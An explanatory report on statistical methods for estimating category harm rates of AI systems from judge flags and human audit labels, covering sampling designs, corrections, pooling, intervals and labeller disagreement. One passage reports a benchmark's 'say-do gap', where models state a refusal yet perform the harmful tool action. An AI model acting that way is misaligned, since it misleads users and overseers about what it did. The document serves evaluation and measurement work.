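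In most of the misses in the newer data, the language model had described the problem. It wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, and 114 of them concerned the order confirmation or the shopping cart. But the rubric had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, and the model scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The final verdict did not depend on the rubric. A conversation failed only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

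The one-in-five figure should not be applied to harm judges, because it comes from quality defects in a single product, and the test conversations over-represented complicated orders, which the judge handled worst. But the fault in the scoring system could easily occur elsewhere. An evaluator who sees no flags for weapons assistance should run the judge on responses known to be harmful and check that its flags reach the results table.

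Human annotators can miss problems too. Two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations and marked 15 and 9 of them as defective, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. An evaluator who plans to report an upper bound from a sample with no observed harms should therefore have more than one person read each item.

### Sampling by flag status

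With the same number of labels, an evaluator can get a more precise rate by sampling flagged and unflagged items separately. The estimate is then

share flagged × harmful share of audited flagged items + share unflagged × harmful share of audited unflagged items.

Suppose 5 of the 500 weapons responses are harmful, and the judge flags 14 responses, including 4 of the harmful ones. The evaluator labels all 14 flagged responses and a random 81 of the 486 unflagged ones. Each of those 81 represents six unflagged responses, so if the missed harmful response is among them, it adds 6/500, or 1.2 percentage points, to the estimate, which is more than the entire true rate of 1%.

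| Harmful items among the 81 | Chance | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in 6 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 2.0% |

The estimate averages exactly 1.0% over repeated audits, although no single audit can produce that value. Its standard error is 0.45 percentage points, about half the 0.92 points you would get from a random sample of 95 of all 500 responses.

The usual ways of measuring uncertainty fail when the unflagged sample contains no harm. A bootstrap would resample the same 81 harmless labels and return 0.8% every time. Yet the unflagged responses could plausibly include up to 16 missed harms, according to the exact calculation used earlier. Adding the 4 known harmful responses gives an upper bound of 20 in 500, or 4%.

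The safety benchmark *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one or two labels can matter. It gave 30 language models harmful workplace requests in five languages, along with software tools for carrying them out. It measured how often a model refuses or objects in its text but performs the harmful action anyway, which the paper calls a say-do gap. A language-model judge found this gap in 8.57% of the 16,822 cases where a model had made a substantive tool call. One author then labelled 83 Portuguese cases, sampled according to the judge's label.

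| Judge's label | Share of all cases | Cases labelled | Say-do gap according to the person | Adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 86.19% | 24 | 2 | 7.18 points |
| Say-do gap | 8.57% | 21 | 14 | 5.71 points |
| Redirected | 4.07% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 1.17% | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The reweighted estimate is 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. More than half of it comes from two cases that the judge labelled as plain compliance. Each adds 3.6 points because the 24 audited cases with that label represent 86% of the total. One fewer such case would have given 9.3%, and one more 16.5%. The judge's rate of 8.57% is well inside the interval, so the audit does not show that the judge undercounts.

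The say-do gap is a kind of inconsistency, so its frequency is not a harm rate. Bonás and colleagues also estimated the share of these cases in which the action was harmful at all. The judge's estimate was 94.76%, while the reweighted human labels gave 82.53%, with an interval from 69.39% to 92.90%. The judge's estimate is above this interval, which suggests that the judge overcounts harmful actions.

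Both corrections assume that the judge makes the same mistakes in every language as in Portuguese. Its say-do gap rates ranged from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin, and no Mandarin case has a human label. On a set of 607 responses, the rate was 8.73% with the main judge and 8.24% and 6.92% with two others. Comparing these rates would not reveal cases that all three judges misclassify.

### Deciding which items to label

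In the weapons example, sampling 81 of the unflagged responses was an arbitrary choice. Under the standard rule, Neyman allocation, the evaluator labels responses from each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. The evaluator has to estimate that standard deviation from a pilot sample.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a two-stage version, designed for measuring how often a model's outputs are correct. People first label a pilot sample of m items from each group, where m is about 10. If X of them are positive, the method estimates the group's rate as (X + ½)/(m + 1) instead of X/m, and uses that estimate to calculate the standard deviation and allocate the remaining labels.

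The added half matters a great deal for rare harms. Suppose a pilot finds 3 harmful responses among 10 flagged responses and none among 10 unflagged ones. The ordinary formula would give the unflagged group a standard deviation of zero, so the group would appear to need no more labels, even though any harms the classifier missed are in it. With the adjustment, the group's estimated rate is 4.5% and its standard deviation is 0.21. The 476 remaining unflagged responses then get a weight of 99, compared with about 2 for the 4 remaining flagged responses, so nearly all further labels go to the unflagged group.

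Evaluators can form the groups in other ways, such as by language or by the judge's confidence. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), varying the sampling rate saves the most human reviews when the judge predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others.

An evaluator with a score for each item can give high-scoring items a greater chance of selection. Items are then weighted by one over their chance of selection, so an item with a very small chance would get an enormous weight. To limit this, the evaluator should set a minimum chance. With a minimum of one in six, no single harmful response found among the 500 weapons responses could add more than 1.2 percentage points to the estimated rate.

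Content platforms use similar designs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) explains that a platform cannot rely on user reports because people under-report many harms, some do not report content they were looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to monitor. A sample with known selection probabilities avoids these problems. But if a language model labels the sample, as in that method, its false alarms can still outnumber the real cases in a rare category, so the evaluator needs some human labels to correct for them.

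### Partial pooling with a beta prior

When a category has too few labels, the evaluator can turn to partial pooling. A simple version describes the likely category rates with a beta distribution, which is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to

tᵃ⁻¹ (1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹.

This is the *prior*, the distribution before looking at the category's own labels. If y of the n labelled items are harmful, the probability of that result is proportional to tʸ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Multiplying the two gives

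tᵃ⁺ʸ⁻¹ (1 − t)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ʸ⁻¹,

which is another beta distribution, with a + y in place of a and b + n − y in place of b. The mean of a beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both. Writing μ for the prior mean, a/(a + b), and k for the prior weight, a + b, the new mean is

pooled estimate = (kμ + y) / (k + n).

A prior with mean μ and weight k therefore acts like k extra labels, of which a share μ are harmful. With a mean of 5% and a weight of 40, it acts like 40 extra labels, 2 of them harmful.

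| Harmful items found | Labelled rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 2 / 100 = 2% |
| 3 of 60 | 5% | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| 12 of 60 | 20% | 14 / 100 = 14% |
| 120 of 600 | 20% | 122 / 640 = 19% |

The method replaces an implausible estimate of zero with 2%, with a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.2% to 5.5%. It also lowers an estimate of 20% to 14%, although ten times as many labels would almost eliminate that effect.

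The prior weight k reflects an assumption about how much the rates differ between categories. The standard deviation of the rates in a beta distribution is √(μ(1 − μ)/(k + 1)), which is 3.4 percentage points for this prior. Evaluators usually estimate the weight from the categories themselves. In the invented evaluation, the four true rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.0 points, depending on the formula, which would give a weight of about 25 to 34. But an estimate from four categories is very uncertain, and one unusual category can change it a lot.

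Whether pooling helps depends on the category's true rate. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) with 60 labels from a large supply and the same prior:

| True rate | Average pooled estimate | Typical error, labels alone | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 2% | 3.2% | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 5.0% | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
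| 10% | 8.0% | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 14.0% | 5.2 points | 6.8 points |

Pooling reduces the error for true rates between about 1.7% and 14%. For weapons assistance, which has a true rate of 1%, pooling does slightly worse than the labels alone because it pulls the estimate towards the rates of more common harms. This may be tolerable, since an estimate of 2.6% is more cautious than an estimate of zero.

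The error at 20% is more dangerous. A safety evaluation should find any category that is much worse than the others, and pooling makes such a category look more normal. Suppose a developer will not release a system if any category has a harm rate above 15%. A category with 12 harmful items in 60 would fail on its labelled rate of 20% but pass on its pooled estimate of 14%. The pooled analysis also gives a probability of about 36% that the true rate is above the limit, so a decision based only on the 14% estimate would ignore a substantial risk.

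An evaluator can test for this problem by calculating how likely the category's labels would be under the prior. A category drawn from this prior would have 12 or more harmful items in 60 only about 1% of the time. This suggests that the category does not resemble the others, so the evaluator should report its unpooled rate and label more items. The test is weaker for small samples. Two harmful items in 10 would also give a rate of 20%, but that result would not be very surprising for a category with a true rate of 5%.

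### Methods for many small groups

Fairness researchers have developed more elaborate forms of pooling because they often need error rates for small groups, such as women over 64. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) treats each group's observed rate as its true rate plus normally distributed noise, with less noise in larger groups. It models the true rate as the sum of an effect shared by all groups and separate effects for the group's sex, its age band, and the combination of the two. A safety evaluator could replace sex and age with harm category and language.

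The amount of pooling depends on how large each kind of effect is. For example, if age matters but sex does not, the estimate for women over 64 should borrow mostly from men over 64. SureMap chooses these effect sizes with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error of the pooled rates without setting any labels aside. It can also use summary results from other evaluations of the same model to choose the values it pools towards.

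Khodak and colleagues tested this on census data from 50 US states and territories, measuring how often a classifier wrongly predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. With a tenth of the data, SureMap roughly halved the average error in a typical state compared with using each group's own rate, and it reduced the error in all but two of the 50. In a speech recognition test with 20 sets of recordings, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. With results from just one other evaluation, SureMap was more accurate than methods that used none. With no other evaluation to draw on, it was clearly more accurate than its competitors on two datasets and about as accurate as the best of them on a third.

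Nobody appears to have tested SureMap on harm rates, and some of its assumptions fit them poorly. It uses one variance for the labels in all groups. In the invented evaluation, the variance averaged over all responses is about six times the variance within weapons assistance, so SureMap would treat the weapons labels as much noisier than they are and pool them too heavily. The normal approximation is also poor when a group has few or no harmful items, and SureMap's tests left out groups with fewer than 40 items. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards smaller differences between groups, which could make a model look fairer than it is, and they urge users to examine confidence intervals as well.

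An older approach pools information about the classifier instead of the rates. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, used a few labelled examples to learn how to adjust a classifier's scores in each group, assuming the adjustments would be similar across groups. They then applied these adjustments to the scores of all the unlabelled examples. The work predates today's language-model judges and used conventional classifiers on data on subjects including credit, income and criminal reoffending.

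In one test with only 10 labels, Ji and colleagues estimated the difference in a classifier's accuracy between racial groups in census data. The average error was 16.5 points from the labels alone and 3.9 points with the adjusted scores. The method had the lowest error in all 40 comparisons of this kind. When they estimated differences in sensitivity with 200 labels, it had the lowest error in 31 of 32 comparisons.

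But the intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Ji and colleagues thought this was probably because their adjustment curve had the wrong shape, which creates a bias that unlabelled data cannot remove. Their data also contained no rare outcomes, since the positive class made up at least 11% of every dataset. An evaluator could still assume that adjustments are similar across categories, then use PPI++ to remove the remaining bias in categories with enough labels.

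### Choosing among the options

Labelling more responses is the best solution when it is feasible. Labelling all 500 weapons responses would give their harm rate with no sampling error. When the supply of responses is large, getting a standard error of half the true rate t takes about 4/t labels, which is 400 at a true rate of 1% and 4,000 at 0.1%.

Direct measurement becomes impractical at much lower rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, note that measuring a failure rate near 1 in 100,000 can require hundreds of thousands of responses. They instead examine how safety training changed the probabilities a model gives to each token, or piece of text. They use that change to make failures more common, measure the rate at this amplified level, and extrapolate back to the original model. With up to about 1,000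 labelled responses and a scan of unlabelled ones, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000, but not to detect a doubling. An outside evaluator may also lack access to the token probabilities.

If the budget for labels is fixed, targeted sampling should come next. It improves precision without assuming that categories are alike, as long as every item has a reasonable chance of being selected. Partial pooling is worth adding when there are several comparable categories and the labels for the category being estimated do not conflict with the prior. It is a poor choice when the evaluation is meant to find out whether one category is unusually bad.

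When none of these gives a useful estimate, the evaluator can report only an upper bound. Meta does this for violations that people view very rarely, according to *Prevalence metric*, its description of how it measures violations on its platforms. By contrast, its example for adult nudity is a range of 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. An upper bound may be disappointingly high, but it doesn't depend on other categories.

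Merging categories should usually be the last resort. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) describes an audit of a hospital's COVID-19 risk model in which small samples forced the researchers to put all patients who were neither white nor Black into one group. That group included Asian and American Indian patients, so the audit could not show any differences in the model's error rates between them. The researchers later developed estimators that borrow information across groups so that they could report on each group separately.

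Merging can be reasonable for an intermediate quantity such as the precision of enforcement, the share of enforcement actions that are correct. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company measures precision separately for each harm, because precision on spam is a poor guide to precision on violence and incitement. If a subset has too few samples, Meta uses the precision at the next level of aggregation. This still carries the risk of pooling error rates described in the previous section.

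The loss of information is more serious for a published harm rate. Merging weapons assistance with self-harm advice in the invented evaluation would give a rate of 35 in 2,000, or 1.75%. If an update raised the weapons rate from 1% to 6%, the merged rate would rise only to 3%, and readers could not tell which category had got worse.

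## Reporting category rates and checking those of others

Readers can only judge a published category rate if they know what it counts, how the evaluator produced it and how far off it might be. For fraud in the invented evaluation, a complete row of the results table would contain the following, shown here as a list so that it fits on the page:

| Column | Entry for fraud |
|---|---|
| Tested system | Model version and date, run without the product's filters |
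| Target items | 3,000 responses to the set's fraud prompts, each counted once; not a sample of ordinary use |
| Labelling rule | Harmful if the response gives usable help with deceiving someone for money (policy version 2) |
| Predictor | Judge model and version, instructions version 4, yes-or-no flags |
| Flagged | 249 of 3,000 (8.3%) |
| Audit sample | 300 random responses, 15 of them harmful |
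| Labellers | Two people per response, a third to settle disputes; both marked 12 as harmful, at least one marked 18 |
| Judge's record in the audit | Flagged 13 of 15 harmful and 11 of 285 harmless responses |
| Correction | PPI++ with λ = 0.53, using fraud labels only |
| Corrected rate | 5.2% |
| 95% interval | 3.4% to 6.9% for fraud alone; 2.9% to 7.4% if all four categories' intervals are to hold together |

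A reader can repeat the calculation from the counts. The judge flagged 24 of the 300 audited responses, or 8.0%, so the corrected rate is 5.0% + 0.53 × (8.3% − 8.0%) = 5.2%.

The predictor's name and version matter because judges disagree about which categories are bad. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three safety judges on the same responses and measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of judges scored 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. One judge, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime but more about chemical weapons and explosives. Switching judges would therefore change the order of the categories as well as the overall harm rate. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the judge's exact version, its scoring instructions and the guidelines for human labellers.

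### What belongs in the interval

If the evaluator treated the 3,000 flags as true labels, the 95% interval for fraud would be 7.3% to 9.3%. This interval excludes the true rate of 5% because it does not account for the judge's mistakes.

As in the earlier self-harm example, the standard error also depends on which responses the rate describes. It is 0.89 percentage points if the rate describes only these 3,000 responses, and 0.98 points if it describes all the responses the system might give to such prompts. The judge's error rates are uncertain too. PPI++ accounts for this automatically because it estimates the judge's errors from the audit sample, but an evaluator who uses Rogan-Gladen with a separate calibration set has to add that set's sampling error.

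A bootstrap can include all of these without a new formula for each case. For the broader target, the evaluator

1. draws 300 audited responses at random with replacement, keeping each response's label and flag together
2. draws 2,700 unaudited responses in the same way
3. recalculates λ and the corrected rate from these draws
4. repeats the process several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

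For the narrower target, the evaluator keeps the overall flag rate at 8.3% and redraws only the audit sample. This makes the interval slightly too wide, because a tenth of the responses already have labels. If prompts come in families, the evaluator should draw whole families. A bootstrap is useless for a part of the audit that contains no harmful items, as with the unflagged weapons responses earlier.

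Some judges give different verdicts when run twice on the same response. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, ran one such judge five times on each test answer and averaged the verdicts before resampling, so that each answer counted only once. Fiedler also recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers. Bootstrap intervals do not account for a disputed labelling rule or an unrepresentative set of prompts.

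### The worst of many categories

In a table with many categories, the highest estimated rate is probably above that category's true rate. If 20 categories all had a true rate of 5% and each had 100 human labels, the highest estimate would be 9.4% on average and the lowest 1.4%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on language model leaderboards. Two of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks, shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew 268 tasks with replacement, ranked the models again and recorded how far the new leader's score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After rescaling this excess to 500 tasks, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leading score.

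They also tested the correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the average error in the top-ranked model's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Extending this result to harm categories is an inference, partly because models on a leaderboard attempt the same tasks, while each harm category has its own items. A simpler remedy is to label a fresh random sample from the category with the highest estimated harm rate. In the example with 20 identical categories, the new labels would give a rate of 5% on average.

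Intervals have a related problem. A 95% interval misses the truth 5% of the time, so a long table will probably contain at least one miss. The simplest solution is to divide the 5% by the number of categories, which makes every interval wider:

| Categories | Chance that at least one ordinary interval misses | Standard errors on each side for a joint 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 4 | 19% | 2.50 |
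| 10 | 40% | 2.81 |
| 20 | 64% | 3.02 |

The middle column assumes that the categories' errors are independent. Modenesi and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. In each resample, they divide every group's deviation by its standard error and keep the largest result. The value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of resamples can replace the last column of the table. It is noticeably smaller when errors are correlated, for example when the same prompts appear in several categories. But in their simulations, the method could fail when related observations came in a few large clusters. With 150 clusters and no real errors, the audit raised a false alarm in 9.1% of runs instead of 5%.

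Joint intervals remain valid when readers pick out a category after seeing the results. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about intervals for ranks. Joint intervals don't lower the inflated estimate at the top of the table, though, so fresh labels are still worth collecting.

Wide intervals also make it harder to show that a category is safe. Modenesi and colleagues stress that finding no error in a group does not show that the group has none, and they rule out errors above a given size only if the whole interval is within that limit. If the highest acceptable fraud rate were 8%, the joint interval of 2.9% to 7.4% would support a claim that the system meets the limit, but with a limit of 6% the result would be inconclusive.

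### Comparing tested systems

Evaluators often want to reuse one set of human labels for several systems. With Rogan-Gladen, this is valid only if the judge's error rates are the same for each system. In the next example, an evaluator measures the judge on system A (90% sensitivity, 96% specificity) and uses these values to correct the fraud rates of all three systems. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for each system, but its specificity differs.

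| System | True rate | Judge's actual specificity | Flag rate | Rate after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 96% | 8.30% | 5.0% |
| B | 5% | 93% | 11.15% | 8.3% |
| C | 8% | 98.8% | 8.30% | 5.0% |

The shared correction makes B look much worse than A, although they are equally harmful, and hides that C is worse than both. It also widens the false gap between A and B from 2.85 to 3.3 points, because the formula divides the difference in flag rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J).

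Differences in style can cause such errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in audio-language models, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses and found 3 misses and 43 false alarms. All the false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting legitimate alternatives. A system that explains its refusals would therefore seem more harmful than one that refuses in a single sentence. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses.

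Fiedler tested shared calibration on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 1,290 mathematics questions and 717 biology questions. Judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. A random third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for testing. In the shared version, only Qwen's answers were used to estimate the judge's error rates. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

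| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration, same number of labels as shared | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

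In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overestimated the difference. The study used a single random split, so an unrepresentative set of calibration questions may partly explain this.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J with its interval. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing labels between them. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into an apparent lead for Qwen. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels. PPI++ does not avoid the problem, because it becomes Rogan-Gladen when adapted to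 another system's labels, as Fiedler proves.

The study measured accuracy, with true rates above 70%, so differences in sensitivity caused most of the error. For rare harms, differences in specificity matter more. With 300 random labels per system, an evaluator could estimate the difference in specificity between two systems only to within about 3 points, which is the size of the difference between A and B. Using those labels to correct each system separately with PPI++ works better. Even then, the difference between two fraud rates near 5% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of less than about 2.7 points could be due to chance. Evaluators can reduce this margin by giving both systems the same prompts and drawing the prompts in pairs in the bootstrap.

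### When labellers disagree

All the corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but people disagree about harm. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label the same 1,050 responses from seven models. They agreed on 92.6% of them, with a κ of 0.66, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. The published counts are enough to work out the harm rate under four rules:

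| Rule for calling a response harmful | Responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first person marks it | 161 | 15.3% |
| The second person marks it | 103 | 9.8% |
| Both mark it | 93 | 8.9% |
| At least one marks it | 171 | 16.3% |

The choice of labeller changes the rate by 5.5 points, about five times the standard error from sampling 1,050 responses. Labelling more responses would not reduce this difference, because 68 of the 78 disagreements are in the same direction.

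Mishra and colleagues then used a language-model judge to label all 41,944 responses in their collection, and it marked 3.66% as harmful. It had marked 15.5% of the audited responses as harmful, so the audit cannot be a simple random sample of the collection. If the audit over-represents flagged responses but is otherwise random, reweighting it gives a harm rate of about 5.6% by the first person's standard and 3.1% by the second's. The judge's rate is between the two, and no correction formula can determine which person is right.

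Labellers disagree more on some subjects than others. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, the average κ between labellers was 0.31, and they disputed 143 of 525 items. The harm rate was 23.6% after a fifth person settled the disputed items. Dropping those items would have given 17.5%, counting them all as harmless 12.8%, and counting them all as harmful 40%. Agreement was lowest on responses that express pity and highest on physical harm and stereotyping, so changing how disputed items are counted could also change how the categories rank.

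Agreement is lower on borderline items. People agreed with the labels in *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, 88.1% of the time on its original requests but only 72.6% on responses chosen to be close to the policy's limits. Agreement measured on clear cases is therefore little help in judging labels on difficult ones.

A precise rule removes some disagreements, but others reflect different values. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and they warn that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. An evaluator should say who labelled the items and whose standard the rule represents. Publishing the rate under each reasonable rule beside the main estimate also helps, because a single wider interval would hide why the rates differ. For the fraud audit, counting only the 12 responses that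 both people marked would give a labelled rate of 4%, and counting all 18 would give 6%.

### Weighting by actual use

To weight benchmark rates by actual use, as mentioned in the first section, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts that a model does not refuse by the share of real queries in that category. They took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and category shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024:

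| Category | Not refused | Share of real queries | Estimated frequency per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The paper's main text swaps the results for sexual content and violence, so this table uses the results as given in its appendix. The model failed to refuse sexual prompts about nine times as often as self-harm prompts, but the estimated frequencies for the two categories differ by a factor of about 1,000.

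The calculation assumes that the model refuses ordinary requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A response that isn't a refusal may also be harmless, and AIR 2024 has a separate score for ambiguous responses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical and say they want to show the effect of prevalence, not to estimate risk precisely. The result also doesn't account for severity, so a rare category may still matter most.

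Reweighted figures can reflect how many people use a system as well as how it behaves. Yu and colleagues, for example, estimated the potential harm from poor replies to teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed ChatGPT has a far larger share of users. That comparison can help a health agency decide where to act first, but it doesn't show which model is safer. An evaluator who reweights should therefore publish the original rates as well.

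### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Check that settles it |
|---|---|
| The rates are raw flag counts | Label a random sample in each category and compare its harm rate with the flag rate |
| The intervals are very narrow and the audit is small or missing | Recalculate them with a bootstrap that redraws the human labels |
| One sensitivity and one specificity correct every category | Ask for the audit counts by category and repeat the correction with them |
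| People labelled only flagged items | Label a random sample of unflagged items |
| A category has a rate of exactly zero | Find out how many random items people labelled, calculate the upper bound, and run the judge on responses known to be harmful |
| The headline is about the worst of many categories | Label a fresh random sample from that category |
| Several systems share one calibration set | Audit each system separately and correct its rate with its own labels |
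| A rate changed when the judge, policy or prompts also changed | Run the old and new systems through the same pipeline |
| One person labelled everything, or the evaluator dropped disputed items | Have a second person label a random subset, and recalculate the rate with disputed items counted each way |
| A benchmark rate appears as the risk to users | Measure the rate on a random sample of real conversations |
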